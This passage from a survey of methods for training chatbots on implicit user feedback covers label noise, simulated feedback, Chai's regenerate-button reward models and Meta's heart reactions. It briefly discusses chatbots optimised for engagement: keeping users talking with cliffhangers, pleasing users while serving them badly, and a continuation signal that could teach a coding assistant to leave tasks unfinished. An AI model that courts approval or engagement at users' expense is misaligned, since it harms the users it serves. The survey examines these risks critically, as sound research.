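Taken literally, those labels are often wrong. Another user's headline may be clear, accurate and just what the target user would have wanted, and training the model to avoid it damages skills that everybody shares. Ma and colleagues call this preference overlap. They borrow a correction from methods for learning when only positive examples have reliable labels. If a share α of the other users' data would suit the target user as well, the loss from treating everything in that pool as disliked is too large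 by α times the loss from treating the target's own data as disliked. Their method, C-BPO, subtracts the excess:

$$L = L^{+}_{\text{own}} + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\max\big(0,\; L^{-}_{\text{others}} - \alpha\,L^{-}_{\text{own}}\big)$$

The superscripts mark whether the loss treats the data as liked or disliked, and α here is unrelated to the α in PRO. A classifier trained to distinguish the target user's history from other users' histories provides an estimate of α.

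The researchers tested the method on five tasks, including headlines, product reviews and scientific abstracts, and scored the output by its word overlap with what the person had written. On the main score, KTO and BCO did worse than plain fine-tuning on the person's own history in all five tasks, while C-BPO did better in all five. For reviews, fine-tuning scored 0.319, KTO 0.298, BCO 0.315 and C-BPO 0.353. In a separate test, KTO and BCO declined most when the "disliked" writing came from people similar to the target user, as one would expect if overlap between their writing and the user's is the cause.

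C-BPO needs other users' raw histories, which Ma and colleagues name as a privacy risk. Its negative labels mean only that someone else wrote the text, not that the user disliked it. A high overlap score shows that the model can imitate how a person writes, which may differ from what that person wants to read.

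## Testing methods with feedback simulated from public datasets

Researchers tested KTO, BCO and PRO on simulated likes and dislikes, which they derived from public comparisons and scores because few of them run a chatbot with real users. With simulated feedback, unlike feedback from a live product, researchers know which answer was better, can choose how many labels are wrong, and can repeat the experiment at another error rate. But they also decide how the simulated users behave, so a method may do well only because those users are easy to learn from.

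### Early simulations in translation and question answering

In these simulations, a system produces one output, the experimenter scores it against a correct answer, and the system receives only the score. *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation* (2016) already calls this design standard. *Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback* (2018) used the coarsest possible score. A program that turned questions into database queries got 1 for a query identical to the correct one and 0 for anything else.

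Real ratings are messier, so *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber, 2017) tested how well a translation system could tolerate messy ratings. The simulated rating was BLEU, which measures how closely a translation's wording matches a reference translation. With exact scores, one pass over the data raised the average BLEU score by 2.82 points for German to English and 1.08 points for Chinese to English. The researchers then degraded the scores in several ways.

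| Change to the simulated rating | Effect on the improvement |
|---|---|
| Rounded to six or more levels | None |
| Rounded to 0 or 1 | Smaller, but still at least one point |
| Random error a fifth as large as that of human raters | None |
| Random error as large as that of human raters | About 30% smaller |
| Moderately harsh or generous rater | At most about 10% smaller |
| Extremely harsh rater | Up to 35% smaller |

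They estimated the human error from 7,200 translations that several crowdworkers had each rated, which makes this simulation more realistic than many later ones. The simulated harsh and generous raters are less realistic, because a single formula shifted every score in a run. A better translation therefore still got a better rating, which a real mix of harsh and generous people would not guarantee.

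*Simulating Bandit Learning from User Feedback for Extractive Question Answering* (Gao, Choi and Artzi, 2022) used six existing datasets to simulate user feedback for models that answer a question by picking out a phrase from a text. The initial models were trained on as few as 64 examples. Feedback on their own answers improved them considerably, and the weakest models gained the most.

### Making likes and dislikes from comparisons and ratings

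The simplest way to simulate feedback for chatbots is to split each comparison into a liked winner and a disliked loser, as Ethayarajh and colleagues did for KTO. Likes and dislikes are then equally common, and every prompt has one of each. These labels don't mean the same thing as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because a comparison always has a loser, even when both responses are good.

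Suppose that 80% of responses are good and that the two responses to a prompt are good or bad independently of each other. Both are then good in 64% of pairs and both are bad in 4%. Each of these pairs produces one label that is wrong about whether the response was good, so 34% of all labels are wrong. The dislikes are much less accurate than the likes, since 64% of dislikes fall on good responses and only 4% of likes fall on bad ones. A method that learns from such data is in effect learning from comparisons without being told which responses were paired.

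Thresholding gives labels closer to real thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. The researcher takes a dataset with individual ratings and counts every response above a chosen score as liked. For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 scored four responses to each of about 64,000 prompts. HelpSteer has ratings by hired annotators. OpenAssistant's volunteers both ranked alternative replies and rated single ones, so its data suits either method.

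The simulated feedback depends heavily on the threshold for a like. If four responses to a prompt have scores of 5, 4, 4 and 3, a threshold of 4 yields three likes, while a threshold of 5, as in the tests of BCO, yields one. Differences between scores on the same side of the threshold are lost. But a hard prompt can get four dislikes and an easy one four likes, as would happen with real users. This happens more in HelpSteer than in HelpSteer2, whose ratings depend much less on the prompt. UltraFeedback lacks the differences between lenient and strict users, because a single model gave all the scores.

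### Letting a model play the user

Both recipes can only label responses already in a dataset. To label new responses, researchers need a stand-in for the user, usually a reward model. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on human comparisons and treated its judgments as correct. They used a smaller, 770-million-parameter language model to generate eight responses to each prompt and grouped these at random into four pairs. They then used the reward model to label the better response in each pair and deliberately added errors to the labels.

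A language model can also play the user by predicting what the user would type next. Zhang, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal*, start from the idea that people tend to thank a helpful assistant and complain to an unhelpful one. They wrote sets of positive remarks, such as "That makes perfect sense!", and negative ones, such as "That makes no sense!". An instruction-tuned language model then calculates how probable each remark would be as the user's next message. If *F*⁺ is the positive set and *F*⁻ the negative set, the reward of response *y* to prompt *x* is

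$$s(x,y) = \frac{1}{|F^+|}\sum_{f\in F^+}\log p(f\mid x,y)\;-\;\frac{1}{|F^-|}\sum_{f\in F^-}\log p(f\mid x,y)$$

In an invented example with one remark of each kind, suppose the praise has a log probability of −9 after a good response and the complaint has one of −14. The reward is the difference, 5. If the values after a bad response are −12 and −11, its reward is −1. Zhang and colleagues used ten positive and ten negative remarks for each of three qualities (clarity, engagingness and following instructions) and averaged the three results. To produce training data, they had a model write several responses to each prompt and kept the ones with the highest and lowest rewards.

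With Llama 3 8B as the simulated user, the method picked the preferred response an average of 66.4% of the time across eight benchmarks. Using the probability of the response itself as the reward gave 56.3%. The method needed the subtraction, since accuracy fell to 57.5% without the positive remarks and to 54.7% without the negative ones. This is probably because some responses make any short remark more likely, whatever its tone.

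Training on these labels had mixed results. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3 8B improved from 28.7% to 33.2% with DPO and 30.6% with KTO, while Qwen2 7B dropped from 29.7% to 28.8% with DPO and 26.2% with KTO. The researchers then fine-tuned the simulated user on 100,000 written critiques of model answers, which GPT-3.5 had rephrased as things a user might say. After this, both models scored between 33% and 34.3% with either method. DPO was still slightly ahead of KTO, as expected when every liked response comes with a disliked one to the same prompt. Labels from ArmoRM, a reward model trained on about a million comparisons, raised Llama to 41.4%, while the best result from follow-up remarks was 35.2%.

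None of this work used messages from real users. Zhang and colleagues chose rewritten critiques over real conversations because real logs are noisy and expensive to clean. Their results therefore show that a language model can predict fairly well which answers people would thank it for, but give little evidence about learning from what people actually type.

### A simulated regenerate button

Researchers can combine these pieces to simulate a user who keeps asking for another answer until satisfied. The numbers in the following example are invented.

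1. A model writes four responses to each prompt, and a separate reward model scores them from 0 to 10.
2. The simulated user reads the responses one at a time, in random order, and is satisfied with any score of 6 or more.
3. A dissatisfied user presses regenerate and a satisfied user stops. One time in ten, at random, the user does the opposite.
4. The user can press the button at most twice, and so reads at most three responses.
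5. A response counts as disliked if the user pressed regenerate after it, and as liked if the user stopped there with the button still available. A third response gets no label, because the user could not have rejected it.

Four prompts might go as follows, with unread responses in brackets.

| Prompt | Scores in order | What the user does | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 7, (5, 8) | Regenerates, then stops | 4 disliked, 7 liked |
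| B | 3, 5, 4, (9) | Regenerates twice and runs out | 3 disliked, 5 disliked |
| C | 8, 6, (2, 5) | Regenerates by mistake, then stops | 8 disliked, 6 liked |
| D | 6, (9, 7, 2) | Stops | 6 liked |

The log contains seven labels, one of them wrong. The best responses to prompts A, B and D have no label because the user never read them. A complete set of comparisons would have six pairs per prompt, or 24 in all, including the one where 9 beats 6 on prompt D.

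The error rate of 10% does not carry over evenly to the labels. If a share *q* of responses is satisfactory and users do the opposite of what they mean with probability *e*, the share of dislikes that fall on good responses is

$$\frac{q\,e}{q\,e + (1-q)(1-e)}$$

With *q* = 0.6 and *e* = 0.1, 14% of dislikes fall on good responses, but only 7% of likes fall on bad ones. If *q* rises to 0.9, half of dislikes fall on good responses. As the model improves, we can infer less about quality from a press of the button, provided people keep pressing it out of curiosity at the same rate.

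Retries also change the mix of prompts. Suppose half the prompts are easy, with 90% of responses satisfactory, and half are hard, with 30% satisfactory. If each retry is an independent draw, hard prompts account for 84% of the dislikes and 37% of the likes. A method that doesn't adjust for the prompt could then train the model to avoid whatever is typical of answers to hard questions. BCO's prompt weights address this problem.

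To judge a training method, the researcher would train one model on the retry labels, another on the same responses with the labels shuffled, and a third on all the comparisons. If these beat the original model in 57%, 50% and 60% of cases, the retry labels have produced 70% of the gain that the full comparisons gave over the shuffled control. The control is needed because training on well-chosen text can improve a model even when the labels are meaningless. The log can't contain more information about how the responses rank than the full comparisons do, but a model trained on it could still perform better, since KTO has sometimes beaten DPO on the same data. A different reward model, or people, should do the final judging, so that a method gets no credit for exploiting the simulated user's quirks.

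### What happens when researchers add errors

This kind of set-up lets researchers measure the damage that wrong labels do. Gao and colleagues trained models with DPO on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and holding helpful conversations, and varied the label error rate from 5% to 50%. Below an error rate of 30%, raising it by ten points lowered the win rate against the starting model by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still beat the starting model with 45% of labels wrong, but with 50% wrong it did worse.

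The inverse-square increase in the data needed under random label flips predicts this accelerating decline. Raising the share of wrong labels from 40% to 45%, for instance, cuts the effective amount of data by another three quarters.

The researchers also compared three kinds of error. Some simulated users flipped labels at random, some made more mistakes when two responses were close in quality, and some relied on a reward model with random errors in its scores. At the same error rate, all three did about equal harm. Keeping only pairs whose rewards differed by at least 1.39 units improved the results for the last two kinds, even though it discarded more than half the data, because most of those mistakes involved responses close in quality. It did not help against random flips. Stronger KL penalties did not help in general either, and increasing dropout, which randomly switches off parts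 of the network during training, made the results worse.

The filter used the true reward model to measure the gap. A developer who had that model would not need noisy labels, so the benefit in practice is probably smaller. Other simulations give their methods a similar advantage. For example, *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) gave the error-corrected version of DPO the exact share of flipped labels.

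Models can learn some preferences from much noisier feedback than others. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, proved that if the model's internal representations of the two sides of a preference are far apart, accuracy stays close to perfect until the error rate *e* is near one half, given enough data. If they are close together, the amount of data needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2*e*)². They then trained Llama 3.1 8B to express or reject certain attitudes. Accuracy held up well for a willingness to make "acausal trades" (a kind of deal between parties who cannot communicate), where the two sides were 18.3 units apart. For a desire to remove safety precautions, where the distance was 5.1, accuracy soon began to fall almost linearly as the error rate rose. A noisy log may therefore reveal obvious faults in a chatbot's answers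 but hide subtle ones.

Results like these depend on how many errors the dataset already had. Im and Li cite estimates that more than 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dialogue dataset, are wrong. If 25% are wrong and a researcher flips 20% of all labels at random, some flips correct existing errors and the true error rate becomes 35%. Existing errors may also explain why Dr. DPO beat ordinary DPO in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) even when no errors were added. Dr. DPO is a version of DPO that gives less weight to pairs the model fits poorly. The table gives win rates against the starting model for one of the models tested.

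| Dataset and method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, DPO | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 |
| HH-RLHF, Dr. DPO | 88.2 | 88.2 | 81.6 |
| Reddit summaries, DPO | 72.2 | 64.6 | 56.1 |
| Reddit summaries, Dr. DPO | 86.8 | 84.3 | 82.9 |

Dr. DPO lost its advantage when the label errors followed a pattern instead of being random. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) flipped labels according to response length, to simulate users who prefer short answers. When 20% or more of the labels were flipped, Dr. DPO did worse than ordinary DPO. A plausible reason is that a model can learn a consistent bias, which makes the wrong labels easy to fit, and Dr. DPO gives more weight to pairs that are easy to fit. Real users' biases are probably more like a preference for short answers than like random flips, so success on random flips is a poor guide to which method to use on a live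 log.

Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, tested KTO itself with a classifier's labelling mistakes rather than deliberately added errors. They trained a small classifier on 500 labelled pairs to predict the preferred response from a language model's internal activity, then used it to label up to 50,000 more. It was right about 60% of the time on HH-RLHF and, in one test, 62% on UltraFeedback. They then used another language model to judge models trained on these labels against models trained on the original ones.

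On HH-RLHF, KTO with imperfect labels won or tied 48% to 60% of comparisons across five models, against 33% to 39% for DPO. On UltraFeedback, DPO did better, with 28% to 48% against KTO's 20% to 31%. The HH-RLHF result may overstate how well KTO handles imperfect labels, because the original labels were so noisy that replacing them did little harm. Setting DPO to treat each label as only 60% certain, a simple change, raised the smallest model's share of wins and ties on HH-RLHF from 37% to 67%.

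Researchers also disagree about how much error to simulate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real annotation error rates between 5% and 20%, while Gao and colleagues collected estimates mostly between 20% and 40%. Both ranges describe annotators or models that compare answers, and the error rate of ordinary clicks could differ from both. The ratio of likes to dislikes is easier to set realistically, because any operator can count them. Tests with equal numbers of each would not have revealed the gibberish that KTO and PRO produced when likes were very rare.

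### Simulated and real feedback compared

The best check on a simulation is to run the same method on real feedback. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues did this in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (2018), using product titles that eBay had translated from English to Spanish. For the simulation, they scored about 62,000 translations against reference translations. For the real feedback, they used 148,000 star ratings that eBay users had given to about 69,000 titles. The table shows the quality of the resulting translations in BLEU.

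| Training | Simulated scores | Real star ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | 28.38 | 28.38 |
| Trained on the logged scores | 30.19 | 28.19 |
| Trained on the same scores, shuffled | 28.20 | 28.19 |
| With a model that predicts scores for new translations | 31.11 | 28.41 |

Training on simulated ratings gave a gain of up to 2.7 points, but training on the real ratings gave none and did no better than training on shuffled ratings. The two results are not fully comparable, because the users had rated translations from eBay's own system, while the simulation used translations from the system in training. But the real ratings were clearly poor. When three bilingual annotators rated 1,000 of the titles again, their scores did not correlate with the users'. The annotators tended to agree with the users' high ratings and disagree with the low ones. Users may have been rating the product,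 the picture or the purchase rather than the translation. The annotators also agreed little with one another, so part of the problem was that product titles are hard to rate.

Kreutzer and colleagues also trained only on translations with five stars, which raised the score to 34.35. Training on a random selection of the same size gave 34.16, so the improvement came almost entirely from training on product titles rather than from the star ratings.

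Behaviour turned out to be more useful than star ratings, because shoppers' searches showed which words they would have used. When a shopper searched in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, the researchers rewarded the words in the title that matched the search. With this reward, 68% of search words appeared in the translations, compared with 63% after training on the same titles without it. BLEU rose only from 34.39 to 34.52.

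Real feedback can also confirm a simulation's results. In *Continually Improving Extractive QA via Human Feedback*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2023) extended the question-answering experiments to real people, who asked questions, received answers and gave feedback over thousands of interactions. The systems improved over time, as the simulation had suggested. These people judged whether a phrase answered a question they had just asked, which is a much clearer task than rating the translation of a product title while shopping.

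A simulated judge's labels can be as useful for training as paid annotators' comparisons. *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (Tao and Li, 2025) trained a model of only 125 million parameters on part of HH-RLHF and used it to label the rest. A student model trained on those labels scored 4.84 on a separate reward model, compared with 4.63 for one trained on the human labels, and GPT-4 rated the two approaches about equally. But the human labels came from crowdworkers who had to judge every pair, so the result is weak evidence about users who choose when to click.

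The largest gap between the public datasets and a live log is that annotators had to rate every item, while users leave most messages unrated. A simulation can include silence, as Morandi and Viswanathan's did, but the researcher has to guess who stays silent and why. The datasets also don't capture timing. An annotator judges an answer on reading it, whereas a user may press thumbs-up on some code and discover an hour later that it doesn't run.

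In most of these experiments, the source of the labels also defined what counted as a good answer. Gao and colleagues labelled the training pairs with a reward model, added errors to the labels, and then used the same reward model to judge the final comparison. Approval and quality therefore differed only by the added errors, so the experiment could not have revealed a model that pleased its users while serving them badly. Labels from a fixed dataset also exist before training starts, so the model cannot change what people approve of. Studying that risk requires simulated users whom the model can influence.

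## Chai's chatbots: the regenerate button as a training label

Chai is a companion app on which millions of people chat with bots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. A user who doesn't like a response can press a button to get another. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on these clicks, which they call retries, and on two other signals. They then tested the reward models on the live app, so users provided both the training labels and the evaluation. They relied on users rather than hired annotators because annotators cost more and find it hard to judge how engaging a response is.

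### Three labels and a choice of four

Each label marks a single response as good or bad.

| Label | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation | The user sent another message | The conversation ended there |
| Retry | The user did not regenerate the response | The user regenerated it |
| Star rating | The response got at least a chosen number of stars | It got fewer |

Retries are unusually common for a coarse signal. Chai Research, the company behind the app, reported serving over 70 million responses a day, of which users retried about 20%, edited 3% and rated 1%. About 9% of responses ended a conversation. An event that happens 20% of the time can convey up to 0.72 bits per response, compared with 0.17 for BlenderBot's thumbs-up.

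The training data consisted of 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a response from the chatbot. A full conversation appears once for every chatbot response, and Chai's conversations average about 11 responses, so the data covers perhaps 4.5 million conversations. The reward models were versions of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They estimated the probability that the latest response was good, given the recent conversation.

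The chatbot was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The researchers had fine-tuned it on novels because ordinary dialogue data made it bland, but they did not train it on the feedback. GPT-J wrote four responses to each message, the reward model scored them, and the app showed the user the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-N (here, N = 4).

Using the reward model to choose among four candidate replies avoids some of the problems with labels given to single replies. All four answer the same message from the same user, so anything the model has learned about hard prompts or harsh users adds about the same amount to every score and has little effect on which reply is chosen. The choice can still be biased towards a style. If users retry less in small talk, for example, the reward model may pick the chattiest of four answers to a serious question.

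Best-of-four also limits how much a faulty reward model can change the chatbot's responses. A given response is at most four times as likely to appear among four draws as in one, so choosing among the four can't make it more than four times as likely as before. Training GPT-J directly against the reward model would have had no such limit.

### Longer conversations or returning users

In most tests, the researchers randomly assigned users to the chatbot with or without a reward model, followed them for at least twelve hours, and compared the average length of their conversations.

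| Label | Training rows | Increase in conversation length |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | 1.5 million | 8.6% |
| Retry | 3 million | 9.0% |
| Retry | 6 million | 16.0% |
| Retry | 12 million | 20.6% |
| Continuation | 12 million | 50.9% |

More data helped more than a bigger reward model did. Increasing the rows of continuation data tenfold added about 11 percentage points. In a test of the combined retry and continuation label, increasing the reward model's parameters tenfold added about 5. The same reward model helped a differently fine-tuned version of GPT-J about as much as it had helped the original.

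Comparing chatbots by conversation length favored continuation labels, because they reward almost exactly what that measure counts. Irvine and colleagues therefore ran a thirty-day test with new users and measured retention, the share still active on day 30. The table gives changes relative to a chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicts | Conversation length | Retry rate | Retention |
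|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10% of users had stayed without a reward model, a 30.3% improvement would mean that 13% stayed with one.

Retry labels barely lengthened conversations but improved retention twice as much as continuation labels did. A character can keep a conversation going by ending every message with a question or a cliffhanger, and the user may reply without enjoying it enough to come back. A user who retries has usually just read a response and wants a different one, so a retry may be closer to a judgment of quality. The researchers normally ran retention tests only on reward models that had beaten the previous best on conversation length. Under that rule, the reward model trained on retry labels would not have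 been tested for retention.

The retention figures have margins of about 4.5 points. If these are standard errors, the gap between retry and continuation labels is about twice its standard error, which suggests a real difference but isn't conclusive. The combined label's lead over retry labels alone could easily be due to chance.

The reward model trained to predict retries was no better at preventing them than the one trained on continuation labels. Continuation labels cut the retry rate by 8.7% and retry labels by 7.9%, and without error margins it is safest to treat these figures as equal. Responses that make people leave and responses that make them retry probably overlap a good deal. Since both models reduced retries by about the same amount, a lower retry rate cannot explain the difference in retention. The retry-trained model must have favoured some other quality that brought people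 back, and the experiment doesn't identify it.

A developer choosing between signals should therefore compare them on an outcome that none of them measures directly. Retention was a better choice for this than conversation length, but it is still a commercial goal. Chai was measuring the success of its own product, and nobody checked whether the users were better off. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) reports that people who used Character.AI, a similar app, mainly for companionship tended to have lower well-being, though people who already feel low may be more likely to seek a companion.

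The paper also looks like a draft. It has a placeholder, "X%", where the benefit of marking the last two responses as bad should be, and another in the margin of error for choosing among 16 responses. The abstract's figure for the increase in conversation length, up to 70%, is higher than any in the tables. The average conversation length excludes conversations of more than 100 messages, because a few very long ones would dominate it. A conversation that grows from 90 messages to 110 is therefore excluded, which lowers the average.

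### Stars, delays and the meaning of continuing

The star ratings were the least useful of the three signals. Users gave four stars, the maximum, to 84% of the responses they rated. A reward model trained to predict four stars increased conversation length by 1.2%, with a margin of error of 2.5 points, so it may have had no effect. Training the reward model to predict at least three stars increased conversation length by 9.8%, and training it to predict at least two increased it by 8.7%.

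The four-star threshold did worse even though it splits the ratings more evenly and can convey up to 0.63 bits per rating, compared with 0.28 for the three-star threshold. This is probably because people disagree about whether a decent response deserves three stars or four, while one or two stars clearly signal a complaint.

Conversation length depends on response speed as well as on what the chatbot writes. When the researchers added a one-second delay, conversations became 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6% shorter. This is partly why they kept to four candidates, even though eight had lengthened conversations by a further 6.9%.

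Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, found the same effect in 4.4 million ChatGPT replies, where users were less likely to continue after congestion slowed a reply. They also studied compar:IA, a French government site where visitors vote between two anonymous models. Doubling the wait for the first answers lowered the chance of a second question by 1.3 percentage points, but slower answers did not do detectably better or worse in the votes. A continuation label will therefore mark some good responses as bad because a server was busy.

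When a user keeps writing to an assistant, it can be a sign of failure rather than the engagement it suggests in a companion app, because people often write again when the first answer didn't work. In a pilot study, *MonitrLLM* (2026), participants reported that 30% of their conversations with follow-up messages had failed, compared with 12% of those with a single exchange. A label that helps a companion app could therefore train a coding assistant to leave tasks unfinished.

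Companies also disagree about which signals are worth keeping. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) mention regenerating as one of the things users do with Meta's chatbots, but they ended up using only predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up.

### What a regenerate click can mean

Irvine and colleagues assumed that a user who retries found the response unsatisfactory, but there are several other reasons to press the button.

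| Reason | The first response | Possible clue in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection | Bad | The user retries repeatedly or edits the text |
| Curiosity | Possibly good | The user goes back to the first response |
| Wish for variety | Probably good | The prompt asks for ideas, names or stories |
| Wish for another style | Good in part | The user asks for a shorter or longer version |
| Technical fault | Missing or cut off | An error code or an empty response |

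There is good evidence that many regenerate clicks are rejections. *User-Driven Value Alignment* (2024) reports that users of companion apps said they regenerated responses, sometimes several times, to get rid of discriminatory remarks. Chai Research regards an edit as a sign of strong frustration because edits typically follow several failed retries.

Programmers do something close to pressing regenerate when they send nearly the same prompt again to a code-editing tool. *Understanding and supporting how developers prompt for LLM-powered code editing in practice* (2025) examines logs from such a tool. About half of consecutive requests concerned the same task, often because the first edit was unsatisfactory, and developers usually changed little in the prompt.

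But people also repeat a request when they liked the answer. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) has a category for users who try again without explaining what was wrong. In one example, a user asked for 20 ideas for summer camp themes, then "20 more make them creative", then "20 more". The last message may only mean that the user wanted a longer list. Cloudscape's *Response regeneration*, a guide for interface designers, describes the regenerate button as a way to explore alternative responses, so people may click it even when they have no complaint.

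Other users want to adjust an answer they mostly accept. In production data from a creative assistant, *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (2026) reports that 44.4% of chat users reformulated their request, compared with 33.1% of those browsing a gallery of search results. Gallery users were looking for better results, while chat users mostly wanted to change the output they had, for instance to make it bluer. Some regenerate buttons now record such reasons. Dartmouth's *How do I regenerate responses to my prompts?* describes a regenerate icon that opens a menu with "Try Again", "Add Details" and "More Concise". A click on "More Concise" is little evidence against the content of the answer.

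ChatGPT did not always exclude regenerations caused by technical faults, though these should be the easiest to remove. It used to ask users who had regenerated a response whether the new one was better or worse. In the OpenAI forum post *Extend*, a user complained of getting this question after server errors, when there was no first response to compare. *Enhancing ChatGPT Feedback Accuracy* reports the same problem. In *Reinforcement learning by feedback improvement suggestion*, another user pointed out that "better" could refer to the response's speed as well as its content.

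Chai's 20% remains one of the few public measurements of how often people regenerate, and none of these sources breaks down the clicks by reason. Rejection probably accounts for a smaller share of clicks now than in Chai's experiments, because GPT-J was a weak model by current standards and produced more responses that users would reject.

The absence of a click is ambiguous too. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) treats feedback such as copying an answer as depending on both the user's preference and their decision to act on it. The same reasoning applies to retries. Suppose users dislike 40% of responses and press the button for half of those. The retry rate is then 20%, as at Chai, and the retry label marks the other 80% of responses as good, even though users disliked a quarter of them.

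Like thumbs ratings, regenerate clicks bias the reward model when users act on some kinds of disappointment more often than others. If people regenerate a dull turn in an adventure story but let a dull remark in small talk pass, the reward model will underrate adventure stories.

### A lone rejection or a pair

Irvine and colleagues used each regenerate click as a negative label on a single response. A developer can instead pair the response the user replaced with the one they kept, and train on the pair with DPO or an ordinary reward model. Because both responses share a prompt and a user, the effects of each cancel out, as in other pairwise data. If every retry at Chai had led to a response the user kept, there would have been about 14 million such pairs a day.

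Suppose that a share *c* of regenerate clicks come from curiosity and the rest are rejections. Suppose also that a rejected response is always worse than the one the user keeps, and that curious users always continue from the newest response. For curious users, the newer response is better only half the time, so *c*/2 of the pairs are wrong. If each click is used alone, to label the response it replaces as bad, the label is wrong whenever a curious user regenerates a good response. If *c* is 30% and 80% of the responses that curious users regenerate are good, 15% of the pairs and 24% of the lone labels are wrong.

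Pairs and lone labels also contain different types of error. When a user regenerates out of curiosity, the pair contains two draws from the same model for the same prompt, so the mistakes favour neither response on average. At a rate of 15%, such random errors roughly double the amount of data needed. Wrong lone labels are concentrated on prompts that make people curious, such as requests for names or story openings, and more data does not correct that bias.

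Pairs depend on a different assumption, that the user compared the two responses and was free to choose either. Someone who continues from the second response may have kept it only because it was the latest. According to a reply in the forum thread *Where are options for choosing better answers in ChatGPT?*, the "Try again" button replaces the earlier response instead of keeping both visible. With such a design, staying with the new response is weak evidence that it was better.

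Where users can switch between versions, their final choice is much more informative than the retry alone. If a user regenerates a response, looks at the alternative and returns to the original, a preference pair based on that choice correctly records the original as the winner, but the retry label would mark it as bad.

Using pairs also leaves some clicks unused. If a user regenerates and then leaves, the pair has no winner, though the click may still be a useful negative label. If a user tries four responses and keeps the last, the log records a preference for it over the other three but no ranking of those three. *Building and Aligning a Dialogue LLM with User Data and RL*, a post by practitioners, recommends training with DPO on the responses that users choose after swiping between alternatives. It also warns that user preference data is noisy and needs substantial filtering.

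### Edits as weak preferences

Regenerating produces another sample from the same model, whereas a user who edits a response can write something the model would not have produced. Chai used each edit only as a yes-or-no sign of frustration. In *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024) treat the edited text as better than the original but not necessarily ideal, since a user may fix only the worst sentence.

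In their theory, *y* is the model's draft, *ȳ* the edited version and *y*\* the best possible response. An edit is α-informative if

$$r(x,\bar y) - r(x,y) \;\ge\; \alpha\,\big(r(x,y^*) - r(x,y)\big) - \xi$$

α is the share of the possible improvement that the user achieves, and ξ allows for edits that fall short or make the text worse. If the draft is worth 4, the best response is worth 10 and the edited version is worth 5.5, the edit gains 1.5 of a possible 6 points, so α is 0.25.

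Tucker and colleagues prove that the average gap between the model's responses and the best possible ones obeys

$$\text{average gap} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\alpha}\big(\text{average ranking loss} + \text{average } \xi\big)$$

The ranking loss measures how badly the system misranks the draft against the edited text. The proof assumes that the system always shows the response it ranks highest, so if the user improves on that response, the system has ranked the two versions wrongly, by the size of the improvement. When α is 0.25, the gap to the best response is at most four times the improvement, apart from noise. Reducing the ranking mistakes must therefore also bring the system closer to the best response. Halving α doubles the bound, so the model can still learn from edits that make only small improvements, but more slowly.

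A language model can't search every possible response for the one it implicitly ranks highest. The researchers' algorithm, CoRLL, instead draws one or more samples, shows the user the highest-ranked one, and trains on the resulting edits with DPO. They tested it on a 7-billion-parameter model that summarised Reddit posts and a 13-billion-parameter assistant. An expert model simulated the user by either offering a slightly better response or rewriting the last few tokens of the draft. The summarisation model improved even when the expert rewrote only the last five tokens of a summary.

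For comparison, they trained models on error-free choices between two of the model's own responses. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each trained model to the original.

| Feedback | Summaries | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better response from the expert | 67.4% | 58.8% |
| The same, with errors | 67.3% | 58.9% |
| Choice between two of the model's responses | 56.0% | 54.4% |

The errors did almost no harm, even though more than 35% of the preferences for summaries and more than 45% of those for the assistant were wrong late in training. They arose mainly when the draft was too good for the expert to improve on, so they were probably milder than random errors.

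The advantage over ordinary comparisons comes partly from the experimental setup. The expert's text came from a model that had already trained on the task, so the learner had a better writer to imitate, while the comparison method had only the learner's own attempts. Real users may be less reliable editors than the expert, and they also have different aims. A Chai user who rewrites a character's line may be steering the story rather than correcting a mistake. That edit is good evidence of what this user wants but weaker evidence of what to show everyone else. It is therefore well suited to the personalised models that Tucker and colleagues have in mind.

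## Meta's chatbots: heart reactions as a reward, and the limits found later

Chai used its reward models only to choose among four finished responses, while Meta trained the chatbot itself to win users' approval. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues describe doing this with heart reactions. Users of the Meta AI assistant can hold a finger on a message to add a heart, and about one message in a thousand gets one. A second Meta team, which built social characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, also trained models to predict user reactions but decided against using them as a direct reward.

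### Why hearts

Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was plentiful, easy to read as praise or criticism, and linked to long-term satisfaction. They used retention as a proxy for satisfaction, counting a new user as retained if they were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. They estimated how retention varied with the share of first-day messages that got each reaction, controlling for differences such as how many prompts a user had sent.

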